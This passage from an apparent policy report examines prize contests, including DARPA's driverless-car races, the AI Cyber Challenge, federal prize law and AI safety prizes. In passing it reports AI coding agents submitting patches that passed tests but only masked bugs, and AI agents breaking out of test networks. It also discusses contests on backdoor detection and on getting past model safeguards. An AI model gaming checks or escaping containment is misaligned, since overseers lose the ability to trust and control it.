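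AI safety contests would also need to give many more people access to the systems they attack. A cryptographer could attack Rijndael with its published description and a desktop computer. Frontier developers keep their best models' weights private, so outside researchers can usually attack them only through an interface the developer controls. Open models avoid this problem, but any published method of defeating their safeguards would work on every copy already in use.

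## DARPA's contests for driverless cars and for software repair

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, usually offers prize money for its contests, unlike NIST. Its best-known contests are three races for driverless vehicles held between 2004 and 2007 and the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, in which AI systems had to find and repair security flaws in software.

### How DARPA designs a contest

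DARPA starts with a goal that nobody can reach yet but somebody might within a few years. As far as possible, it scores entries by measurement rather than opinion, for example by checking whether a vehicle crosses the finish line or whether an input crashes a program.

DARPA also holds its contests in several rounds, which gives the organisers a chance to correct bad rules. DARPA (2023) published draft scoring rules for the AI Cyber Challenge and asked for comments, but the 2024 semifinal still exposed a mistake. A team got no credit for repairing a flaw unless its own system had first proved that the flaw existed, which penalised systems that were good at repairing flaws but weak at finding them. The organisers dropped this condition for the final.

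DARPA combines push and pull funding. Before the 2007 race, it gave 11 teams up to $1 million each to prepare. Small businesses could get $1 million to compete in the AI Cyber Challenge, although Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, says two of its members, Georgia Tech and Samsung, were not eligible.

The AI Cyber Challenge's staged prizes also worked partly as funding. Of the 42 teams that entered, the best seven in the semifinal won $2 million each, according to DARPA (2024), and the top three in the final shared $8.5 million. A team of average ability could therefore expect to win about $540,000 ($22.5 million ÷ 42) for two years of work, which would not pay many engineers. But a team that reached the final had $2 million to spend during the last year. Unlike a grant agency, which has to choose between proposals, DARPA could give this money to teams that had already shown results.

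### Three races

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 150 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of mock city streets |
| First prize | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Finalists | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5, one of them over the time limit | 6 |
| Winner | None | Stanford University | Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors |

The first race followed a route through the Mojave Desert from Barstow, California, to the Nevada border. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle went furthest, at only 7.3 miles. DARPA did not award the $1 million prize, and it announced another race with a prize of $2 million.

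Nineteen months later, all but one of the 23 finalists beat that distance. Stanford's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours 54 minutes, 11 minutes ahead of Carnegie Mellon's fastest car. A team from a Louisiana insurance company, which a funder choosing between grant proposals would probably not have picked, came fourth, 36 minutes behind Stanford.

The 2007 race, held on a closed air force base in California, was harder because the vehicles had to obey traffic laws, give way at junctions and park, among human drivers and other robots. Carnegie Mellon's joint team with General Motors won, and Stanford and Virginia Tech took smaller prizes for second and third place. DARPA paid $5.5 million in prizes over the three races.

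### From the desert to Waymo

Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's driverless car project in 2009. He recruited Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team, and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a driverless motorcycle in the desert races. The project became the company Waymo in 2016. Urmson later co-founded Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. Kyle Vogt, a member of an MIT team in 2004, co-founded Cruise, a former rival of Waymo.

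Some of the technology in driverless cars also came from the races. Stanley's lasers could detect flat ground only a short distance ahead. Its software learned what that ground looked like in the camera image, then searched the image for similar ground further away, which let the car drive faster. David Hall, who ran a loudspeaker company and had entered the desert races, built a spinning sensor with 64 lasers that measured distances in every direction. Five of the six finishers in 2007 used it, as did Google's early cars.

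Waymo now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of November it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

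Both records can be right, because an average over 270 million miles mostly reflects ordinary driving and is of little use in predicting how a car will behave at a police roadblock. The races had the same limit. Six vehicles finished the 2007 course, but finishing did not show that they were ready for real streets. The first driverless taxi service open to the general public began 13 years later, in 2020.

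### How much the races caused

Driverless cars predate DARPA's prizes. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon vehicle steered itself for most of a trip across the United States, and a German team's Mercedes drove itself for most of a journey from Munich to Denmark and back. DARPA had paid for some of the early American work through ordinary contracts. Computers and sensors would have kept improving without the races, and so would the machine learning methods that later helped cars recognise pedestrians. Companies have since spent billions of dollars on the technology, compared with $5.5 million in prizes.

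The best evidence that the races mattered is how much the vehicles improved between 2004 and 2005. The best distance rose from 7 miles to 132, the full length of the course, though computers and sensors improved only a little in those 19 months. The teams did better partly because they had more time to prepare, since many had rushed to build a vehicle for the first race, but they would have had much less reason to continue without a second one.

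The races also brought together engineers from separate laboratories and showed which of them could build something that worked. Google could then hire from the winning teams. Without the races, it might still have started a driverless project, but probably later and with less experienced people. A fair guess is that the races advanced the industry by a few years and decided who would lead it, though the effect can't be reliably measured.

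The Pentagon gained less from the contests. In 2000, Congress had set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles would be uncrewed by 2015, and the military fell far short. The contests had shown that driverless vehicles were possible and trained people to build them, but the main customer was Google.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA next tried the same approach on computer security. In its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, programs attacked each other and defended themselves without human help. DARPA (2016) named Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, the winner. The programs competed on a simplified operating system made for the event, so they could not be used directly on ordinary software.

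The AI Cyber Challenge, or AIxCC, used real open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Hospitals, banks and power companies depend on such software, although volunteers maintain much of it. DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. The prizes totaled $29.5 million, according to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025).

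Each team built a system that could find and repair software flaws by itself. In the final, which opened on 26 June 2025, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours, and their makers could not intervene. The organisers sent them 53 tasks. For some tasks, a system had 12 hours to search a whole program, and for others it had six hours to check a recent change. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models, and its system had almost no other access to the internet.

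Most teams combined fuzzing with language models. Fuzzing, which is older than modern AI, feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any make it crash. A language model can read the code, predict where a flaw is and write an input to trigger it. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how many of the planted flaws fuzzing would find alone. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where an input often has to follow a strict format before the program will process it. Six of the seven teams found at least seven flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, mostly thanks to language models.

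AI companies supplied those models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in credits, or $50,000 per team, for developing their systems, and Microsoft gave cloud credits and advice. The organisers also persuaded Anthropic to let the teams use its models at more than four times the normal rate. The companies got good publicity in return, and the finalists had little reason to try anything else. Only one finalist used an open model that it had trained further for the task, since such training was costly and the result uncertain.

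### One flaw from discovery to accepted patch

One of the planted flaws was in curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data. A web server can send curl a line called X-Powered-By, which names the software the server runs on. The organisers added code that copied this line into a 64-byte space without checking its length. A hostile server could send a longer line, overwrite the neighbouring memory and crash curl, or possibly do worse. *AIxCC curl details* describes the flaw but not how any team handled it, so the team and times below are invented.

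The system receives the altered code and has six hours. After one hour, it submits proof of the bug: a fake server reply with a 100-character line that makes curl crash. After two hours, it submits a patch that checks the line's length before copying it. It also states that the proof and the patch belong together, so a maintainer doesn't have to match them.

Under the scoring guide that AIxCC (2025) issued to the teams, a proof is worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Both lose value with time, because the organisers multiply them by

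0.5 + time left ÷ (2 × total time).

A correct pairing of a proof and a patch earns half of their combined points.

| Submission | Time left | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 5 hours | 2 × 0.917 | 1.83 |
| Patch | 4 hours | 6 × 0.833 | 5.00 |
| Pairing | – | 0.5 × (1.83 + 5.00) | 3.42 |
| Total | | | 10.25 |

The organisers then multiply the total by an accuracy factor,

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

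where r is the share of the system's submissions that were correct. With three correct submissions and one useless patch, r is 75% and the score barely falls, to 10.21. With nine useless patches, r is 25% and the score drops to 7.01. A system can therefore afford a few mistakes but can't profit from flooding the judges with guesses.

To earn points, the patch must stop every crashing input that any team or the organisers have produced for this flaw. A patch that rejected only lines of exactly 100 characters would stop the team's own proof, but a rival's 200-character line would still crash curl, so the patch would score nothing. The patched program must also pass tests of its normal functions. The rules forbid unrealistic repairs, such as fixing an error in how a program releases memory by never releasing any. People checked the patches again after the round.

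### The results

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points and took the $4 million first prize. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with 219.4, and Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, came third with 210.7. Theori had submitted many wrong patches, and without the accuracy penalty it would have come second and won $1.5 million more.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams in the final together found 86% of the planted flaws (54 of 63) and patched 68% (43), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches, using the organisers' data.

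DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Slides from AIxCC show that this is the cost of any successful submission, including a proof or an assessment of somebody else's bug report, not just a fix. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws (43 planted and 11 real) that at least one team patched. This figure is too high for a single system, because several teams often paid to fix the same flaw. The cost of a fix, excluding human review, is probably between $152 and $6,600.

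The scores are also a poor guide to which team had the best methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps in score to systems breaking down. One task needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems. The last-placed team's system ran out of memory early and never recovered. About half of the planted flaws were easy enough for a single standard technique, and a system that applied such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, likewise found the flaws planted in curl fairly obvious and wrote in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) that future contests should be harder.

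DARPA wanted tools that could run unattended, so the contest could reasonably penalise a clever tool for crashing on the third day. But a ranking alone doesn't show which technique works best, which a standards committee would want to know. Zhang and colleagues suggest that organisers enter a simple system of their own for comparison and record why each system fails.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

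The most worrying result comes from a later experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They gave two AI coding agents the planted flaws, with inputs that triggered them. The agents were Claude Code, a general tool from Anthropic, and a simple agent from Team Atlanta's system. Claude Code's patches for 53 flaws passed every automatic check, but experts found that 20 of them were wrong. For the other agent, 26 of the 57 patches that passed were wrong.

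Some of the patches hid the symptom of a bug without fixing its cause. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Other patches changed what the program did. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours, an error that no test had covered.

The best contest systems did better, but even for the top two teams about 16 to 21% of patches were wrong. They tested each patch against several crashing inputs or had a language model review it, which caught some of the errors.

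The same problem would be harder to catch in an AI safety contest with automatic scoring. Experts caught the bad patches by reading them and seeing what they changed, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way.

### After the contest

All seven finalists had to publish their systems as open source to collect their money. AIxCC's public archive also contains the contest software and scoring code. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that got their tools into use on important software. In the podcast episode DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), the agency's director, Stephen Winchell, said each team could earn up to $200,000 of this, in steps of $10,000.

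The extra prize was sensible because free code isn't necessarily usable. The finalists had built their systems for large cloud accounts and spent up to hundreds of dollars on a single task, which a volunteer maintainer can't afford. Trail of Bits (2025) had been frugal, spending $181 per point or about $40,000 in all, and it released a version that runs on a laptop. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues still saw cost and complicated set-up as barriers to adoption. A Georgia Tech laboratory is trying to remove these barriers with OSS-CRS, a project that gives the systems a common interface so that maintainers can run and combine them more easily.

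The contest influenced other people's work sooner. At the semifinal, Team Atlanta's system found a real flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones. Google Project Zero (2024) says this inspired it to search SQLite with its own AI agent, Big Sleep. Big Sleep found a more serious flaw, which the developers fixed the same day, before it reached any official release.

By 2026 general AI models could do much of what the finalists had needed elaborate systems to do. In April Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software through Project Glasswing. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting flaws (The Hacker News, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues argue that the contest's methods are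 still useful, because language models make things up and give different answers on different runs, whereas a crash triggered by a fuzzer is an observed fact. They are probably right about the methods, but the finalists' systems, built around the models of early 2025, may not stay useful for as long.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By mid-November, more than 100,000 software flaws had been publicly recorded for 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of them. Because that share has held steady while the total doubled, attackers are using about twice as many flaws as before.

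Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws by AI. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% had been fixed. In the AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, the teams patched 80% of the planted flaws they found.

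The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since some of its reports were recent and maintainers may have made fixes that the list doesn't yet show. But the gap is too large for that to fully explain it. In the contest, a flaw counted as patched once the judges accepted the repair. Outside it, a maintainer has to read the report, decide whether the flaw is real, check the patch, release a new version and wait for users to install it. AI has made writing the patch fast and cheap, but people still do most of the other work.

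In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model use, and checking them took a person-week. As a rough estimate, if one expert can check patches for 53 flaws in a week, the 4,866 flaws on Anthropic's list would take that expert almost two years. In practice, many maintainers share the work, but a volunteer with a few free hours may receive dozens of reports. Stenberg says one AI company sent curl a list of more than 600 possible problems, some of them mistaken.

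DARPA foresaw part of this. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest, said in the podcast that there were already many efforts to automate discovery and that patching was the gap to fill. The contest moved the field towards patching, but review has since become the bottleneck. A new contest might pay only for repairs that maintainers accept and release, or for tools that quickly show maintainers that a patch is correct. Judging would be slower because the organisers would have to wait for the maintainers.

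### Whether such contests help attackers

Finding a flaw and building an input to trigger it is part of an attacker's work. DARPA paid for seven systems that do this and required the teams to give them away. Zhang and colleagues, who include staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that ran the contest for DARPA, accept that this carries risks. Attackers could adapt the systems to break into computers, learn from published comparisons of the methods, or exploit the real flaws before users have the fixes.

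The organisers reply that the systems repair flaws as well as finding them, so defenders who use them can fix a flaw before an attacker discovers it. To limit the risk from the real flaws, the organisers reported them privately to maintainers and kept the details secret until there was a fix or a standard 90-day period had passed. DARPA argues that attackers already use AI, and that defenders need it more because there are too few people to find and fix flaws by hand. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits said in the podcast that a defender has to protect everything all the time, while an attacker needs only one opening.

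The scoring supports this reply, since a patch was worth three times as much as proof of a flaw. To prove a flaw, teams also only had to cause a crash, which is usually much easier than a working break-in. But the scoring stopped mattering once the code was public, because anyone can download a system and use only the half that finds flaws. The argument that defenders will find flaws first also assumes that they install repairs quickly, and the Glasswing figures give little reason to believe they do.

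Even so, the contest probably added little to the danger. AI companies were training models to write code for commercial reasons, and a model that understands code well can also find its weaknesses, so those models would have become good at hacking without DARPA. A contest could do more harm in a field like biology, which lacks that commercial incentive, because the prize might create a dangerous ability that nobody would otherwise have paid for.

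AI companies now face the same choice with their own products. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra to reviewing and patching code, and blocked requests for working demonstrations of an attack. This makes the model less useful to criminals but may make repairs worse, because the contest's better teams relied on such demonstrations to test their patches. In November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model for finding and fixing flaws. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the company trained it to be more cautious about what its users intend.

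The organisers of an AI safety contest would have to decide what to publish before inviting entries. If they paid people to get past a model's safeguards, they could follow DARPA in paying more for a defence that survives every rival's attack than for the attacks. They could also keep successful attacks private until developers had responded. They should be more reluctant than DARPA was to require that tools be open source, at least when the part of a tool that attacks works well without the part that defends.

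## United States federal prizes and the AI Grand Challenges bill

In January 2011, Congress gave all federal agencies a general power to run prize contests. Most of these contests are far smaller than DARPA's. A bill introduced in 2024, and again in 2026, would use this power to create much larger prizes for AI, possibly including some for AI safety.

### How an agency runs a contest

The rules for federal prizes are in 15 U.S.C. 3719, *Prize competitions*. An agency can offer a prize for solving a particular problem, for bringing neglected ideas to public attention, or for getting people to learn new skills. It can also design other kinds of contest that serve its mission.

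Suppose NIST, the standards agency, wants to offer $2 million for software that detects backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make an AI model misbehave. It first consults people inside and outside the government about the topic. It must then secure the full $2 million, because an agency may not announce a contest until Congress has appropriated the money or an outside donor has promised it in writing. NIST might put in $1.5 million and get $500,000 from an AI company. The company can't receive special treatment in return, but the section doesn't bar it from entering.

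NIST next publishes a notice with the subject, the entry rules, the prize amount and the basis for choosing a winner. The judges may come from private companies, but they may not come from an entrant or have family or financial ties to one. Since the awards exceed $1 million, the head of the agency has to approve them. For a prize above $50 million, the agency would also have to notify Congress and wait 30 days.

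Only American citizens and permanent residents can win cash as individuals, and a company must be incorporated and have its main place of business in the United States. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, the Belgians who designed the AES encryption standard, could not have won a cash prize under this rule. It would also exclude AI safety researchers in London and Toronto from cash prizes, as well as foreign students at American universities who entered by themselves.

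Entrants also take on legal risk. They give up most claims against the government and must carry liability insurance or show that they could pay for any damage, unless the agency waives this requirement. A small team might struggle to insure an AI agent that could break out of a test network, as several agents did in 2026.

The government gets no rights to an entrant's work without written consent. This protects small companies that hope to sell what they build. But if NIST wanted everyone to be able to use the winning backdoor detector, it would need the entrants' consent, probably as a condition of entry.

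### A decade of small contests

*Federal Prize Competitions* (Crawford and Wulkan, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted 814 contests between 2010 and 2020 in the archive of Challenge.gov, the government's prize website. The prizes totaled about $243 million, or about two cents of every $100 of the roughly $1.3 trillion in federal research and development spending.

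The average purse was about $300,000, and it was almost the same for the 71 contests that involved AI, which offered $21 million in total. AI prize money grew from $50,000 in 2010 to $5.9 million in 2020. The table shows the organisers' goals. Some contests had several goals, so the columns add up to more than the number of contests.

| Goal | All contests | AI contests |
|---|---|---|
| Software and applications | 235 | 33 |
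| Ideas | 202 | 11 |
| Creative work, design and multimedia | 182 | 1 |
| Scientific questions | 178 | 18 |
| Technology demonstrations and hardware | 77 | 7 |
| Data analysis, visualisation and algorithms | 40 | 21 |
| Business plans | 8 | 1 |

Few of these contests were grand challenges. Fewer than a tenth asked for hardware or a working demonstration of a technology, as DARPA's races did.

A small contest can still be useful. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, offered $20,000 for AI tools that find unacceptable terms in software licences. Its staff normally needed 7 to 14 days to review and negotiate a licence. The contest produced three winning tools that the agency could license.

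NIST's contests on differential privacy are closer to what AI safety needs. Differential privacy protects individuals in a large dataset while keeping the data useful for research. NIST asked first for descriptions of methods and then for working versions, which it tested against each other. According to Crawford and Wulkan, the contests let NIST clearly compare the competing approaches for the first time.

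### What the archive leaves out

The Challenge.gov archive is incomplete because agencies did not list every contest there. The prize amounts also exclude the cost of running the contests. More importantly, the study's figures cover money and goals, but not what came of the winning entries. To assess results, Crawford and Wulkan rely on a few cases and often on accounts from the sponsoring agencies, which have little reason to report that their contests failed.

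To find out whether a grant would have produced the same tool sooner or for less money, researchers would have to compare problems that agencies tackled with prizes to similar ones that they tackled with grants. Congress could not learn this from even a complete archive.

In a later survey, CSET counted 607 contests from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that "failure is rare". This is not entirely reassuring, because advocates recommend prizes for ambitious goals that may prove impossible, and DARPA's first race had no finishers. If federal contests almost never fail, either most of their goals are modest or the failures go unrecorded. CSET recommends better records, including feedback from participants.

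### What the AI Grand Challenges bill would do

Senators Cory Booker, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich first introduced the bill in 2024. According to FedScoop's *NSF would award millions in AI prizes under bipartisan Senate bill*, that version had a minimum prize of $1 million and a $10 million prize for cancer research. The senators reintroduced the bill as S. 3809 on 9 February 2026. The new version adds a possible multi-stage process and a plan to publish datasets that entrants could use, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech bills of the week*.

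The U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* would give the National Science Foundation (NSF), which mainly funds university research, 12 months to set up a prize programme. The NSF would have to consult the White House science office and ask the public for ideas. For each contest, it would publish a precise problem, a target, a measure of success and a method of checking the results. It would report to Congress within 60 days of each award and on the whole programme every two years.

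The contests could fall into any of 16 categories, from agriculture to quantum computing. One category covers problems with AI itself, including robustness, interpretability, safety, privacy and bias. But the bill requires contests in only "1 or more" of the categories, so the NSF could comply without holding a contest on AI safety.

The only contest the bill requires is on cancer. Within a year, the NSF would have to launch a competition on at least one of the deadliest forms of the disease, with at least $10 million for each winner. The aim is to increase quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long patients live with how healthy they are. This is a good measure of what patients want, but it is slow to assess. If a team built a tool that spotted pancreatic cancer earlier on scans, the judges could measure its accuracy within weeks but would need years to learn whether patients lived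 longer. They would probably have to award the prize for accuracy before knowing its effect on survival.

As written, the bill requires a prize of at least $1 million for each winner, which could also cause problems. A contest with first, second and third prizes would cost at least $3 million, ten times the average purse in the CSET study. The bill allows contests in stages, but the NSF might be unable to award $50,000 for a promising first step.

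The bill provides no funding. The NSF could use its existing budget or ask other agencies, companies and charities to contribute, but under the general prize law it could not announce the cancer contest until it had secured all the prize money, so it might be unable to meet its legal deadline. The NSF also has less experience with contests than many other agencies. It was not among the ten that led the most contests between 2010 and 2020, either overall or in AI.

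### A rival bill and a stalled Congress

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a broader bill later that February. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) treats prizes as one part of a programme on AI standards and research.

| | AI Grand Challenges Act | Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lead organisation | NSF | White House science office and an interagency committee |
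| Prize programme | Required | Optional |
| Contest on AI safety | Optional | Optional |
| Cancer contest | Required | Not mentioned |
| Minimum cash prize | $1 million per winner | None |
| End date | None | Five years after enactment |
| Study of whether prizes work | None | Required |

The rival bill's list of possible topics is more useful for AI safety. It includes controls for AI applications, ways to prevent malicious use, and "mechanistic interpretability", the study of how models work internally.

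The bill's best provision is a study by the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The study would examine whether each technology would have appeared without the prize, whether the prize brought it forward, and whether a grant or contract would have worked as well, with a report due to Congress within 18 months. It might well be worth doing before the government offers $10 million prizes, but the rival bill would let agencies start their AI contests at the same time.

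Neither version of the bill has advanced far. AIP's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker, lists no Senate action on S. 3809 after its introduction. In September the House version, H.R. 7434, was still with the House Science Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026). The committee had approved ten other AI bills in June. If Congress passes neither bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both will lapse, as the 2024 bill did.

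Other House proposals also include prizes. H.R. 9506, *To amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2026), would have the White House science office run an AI prize programme. The *American Leadership in AI Act* and a draft of *The Great American AI Act* from Representative Jay Obernolte's office also have sections on prizes.

### Grants in the Genesis Mission

While Congress considered prizes for AI, the Trump administration mostly chose grants. In November 2025 the president launched the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI and federal data. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs officials to start "coordinated funding opportunities or prize competitions", so they can comply without offering prizes.

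In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy published a list of 26 "challenges" for its Genesis Mission (*Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges*, 2026). These are research priorities, not contests. They include building better data centres faster and digitising old nuclear records, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*.

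A month later the department invited teams to apply for $293 million to work on them (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). That is more than the combined purses of all 814 contests in the CSET study. Teams that get a small first award can apply for a larger one, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026). The department can therefore look at early results before it spends more, one of the advantages of a staged contest, and the teams don't have to pay for the early work themselves.

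Grants and contracts suit many of these goals better than prizes do. People already know how to digitise records, so the department can hire someone to do it. Nuclear fusion, one of the order's priority areas, needs equipment that few teams could afford to build in the hope of winning a prize.

Prizes may fit the mission's work on data better. CSET found 44 earlier contests on AI and data in health and biology, with prizes totalling $24.6 million, that could serve as models. One was the $650,000 PREPARE Challenge, in which entrants first found and prepared data on Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, then built algorithms to detect them early. The order's six priority areas do not include AI safety.

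### What economists have found about money and medals

The best historical evidence comes from farm machinery. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), by the economists Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas, examines the annual contests for inventions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. The data cover about 15,000 entries and almost 2,000 awards of money or medals.

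Prizes attracted many more entries and raised the quality of patents in the same fields at the time. Medals had a bigger effect than money, probably because farmers could not easily judge a new machine before buying it, so a medal from the Society was excellent advertising.

The effect on patents was especially clear when the Society rotated the prize categories on a fixed schedule, as it did for part of the period. A field's turn then did not depend on how promising it looked that year. Without a fixed schedule, the Society might have offered prizes in fields where inventors were already making rapid progress, which could make a simple comparison misleading. The economists also found that inventors moving from fields without prizes could not explain the increase.

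The result may not carry over fully to AI safety. Thousands of farmers wanted better ploughs, so a medal could bring in many sales. A tool that detects hidden abilities in frontier models might have only a dozen possible buyers. Its inventors could still gain academic reputation or a job. But a government that wants a company to invest heavily in such a tool may need to offer more cash or promise to buy the tool.

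In *Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012), Fiona Murray, Scott Stern, Georgina Campbell and Alan MacCormack studied the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, a privately funded $10 million contest for cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. It drew 111 teams with 136 vehicles. The researchers observed the contest, interviewed and surveyed people involved, and compared their findings with economic theory and government advice on prizes.

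They found that real contests differ from the theory in three ways. Theorists usually assume a simple goal, but the organisers also needed rules on safety, emissions and whether a company could realistically manufacture the car. Theorists often treat the prize money as the main reward and as a substitute for a patent, but the teams also wanted publicity and could keep their patents. Theorists mostly ignore the work of running the contest, which was a serious problem.

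This study examined one contest in detail and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the prize improved the cars. Still, both studies suggest that a $1 million minimum is a crude way to attract entrants. The NSF might get more from a smaller cash prize combined with public test results and a respected award.

### Who carries the risk

Prizes appeal to Congress mainly because taxpayers don't pay for failed attempts. But taxpayers still pay for judges, testing and administration, and the agency has to keep the prize money in reserve. If nobody won the cancer prize for five years, the NSF could not spend that $10 million on grants during that time. This matters more when budgets are shrinking. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said total federal research funding would fall in 2027, even as the government pledged $5 billion for AI in science (Kovac,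 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

The prize may also be only a small part of the final cost. Crawford and Wulkan report that DARPA spent about $9 million on prize money for its 2016 hacking contest, and that the Pentagon later gave the winning company contracts worth $8 million and $45 million to develop and deploy its system. The contracts are good evidence that the contest produced something the Pentagon wanted, but the company needed that ordinary contract funding to turn its entry into a product.

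### Newcomers and entrants without money

Contests can bring in people who would never apply for a grant on the subject. One group that entered a federal contest on pain and addiction had never considered using its technology on opioids. It did well and then set up a research programme in the area, according to CSET.

Newcomers often have less money than established laboratories to spend on an entry. In AI safety, the cost of running large models could exclude many of the people that prizes are supposed to attract.

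Agencies can reduce this problem by paying in stages. The Environmental Protection Agency gave two winners of an air-quality contest $20,000 each at first and another $20,000 each a year later, once they had carried out their plans. Another contest, on trust between people and AI, paid $10,000 for a successful proposal, $15,000 after the team had justified its approach and $50,000 after an evaluation. The AI Grand Challenges bill's $1 million minimum could make such small early payments harder. Congress could fix this by applying the minimum only to the final prize.

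### When duplicated effort is worth it

How much of a contest's duplicated effort is wasted depends on how different the teams' methods are. Suppose twenty teams use different methods, each with a 10% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

With ten methods, the chance that at least one works is 65%, so the second ten add 23 percentage points for the same money. But if all twenty teams use the same method, and it works either for everyone or for nobody, the chance stays at 10%.

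Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani found a similar trade-off in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), a study of 9,661 software contests. More rivals reduced each entrant's effort but raised the chance of an outstanding solution. The second effect mattered more when the best approach was highly uncertain.

Interpretability is uncertain enough to justify many competing teams, whereas digitising nuclear records is not. An organiser could also encourage variety by giving awards to several methods.

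### Goals that attract attention

The AI Grand Challenges bill requires a contest on cancer but only allows one on AI safety. This reflects the fact that politicians get more credit for announcing a cancer prize than for announcing a better way to measure errors in AI tests. Cancer research is worth funding, but the government already funds a great deal of it, and drug companies can profit from a successful treatment. AI safety has fewer natural buyers, so the case for spending public money on it is stronger.

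The requirement to publish a precise target and a way to check it should discourage some empty publicity, but it could also push the NSF towards the safety problems that are easiest to score. Removing a known backdoor from a model, for example, is easy to turn into a contest. HackML, a 2020 student competition with $2,250 in prizes, was almost exactly such a contest. If the NSF needs winners to show Congress, it may avoid harder questions, such as whether a very capable model will stay under human control.

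The bill's support from both parties is also weak evidence of how much they value AI safety prizes. Its sponsors include Democrats and Republicans in both chambers, but they have not had to agree on a budget or a safety problem to fund. The House Science Committee approved eight of its ten AI bills in June with no votes against, so such agreement is common in this area. A vote to fund a particular contest with money from another programme would be a better test of support.

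## Prizes for AI safety research

Charities and companies, not governments, have run most of the prize contests on AI safety. The table shows four of them.

| Contest | Goal | Money | Judging | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge, 2022 | A way to train a model to answer honestly about things people can't check | $5,000 to $50,000 per prize | Organisers' opinion | 197 proposals, $274,000 paid, nobody won the top amount |
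| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–23 | Tasks that larger models do worse than smaller ones | $250,000 offered | Test scores, then reviewers | 11 third prizes, no first or second prize |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | New benchmarks for AI safety | $250,000 | Panel of four | Nearly 100 entries, eight winners |
| Jane Street's puzzle, 2026 | Hidden triggers in language models | $50,000 | Organisers' answer key | About 100 entrants, three of whom solved one of the three main models |

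### Honest answers about things nobody can see

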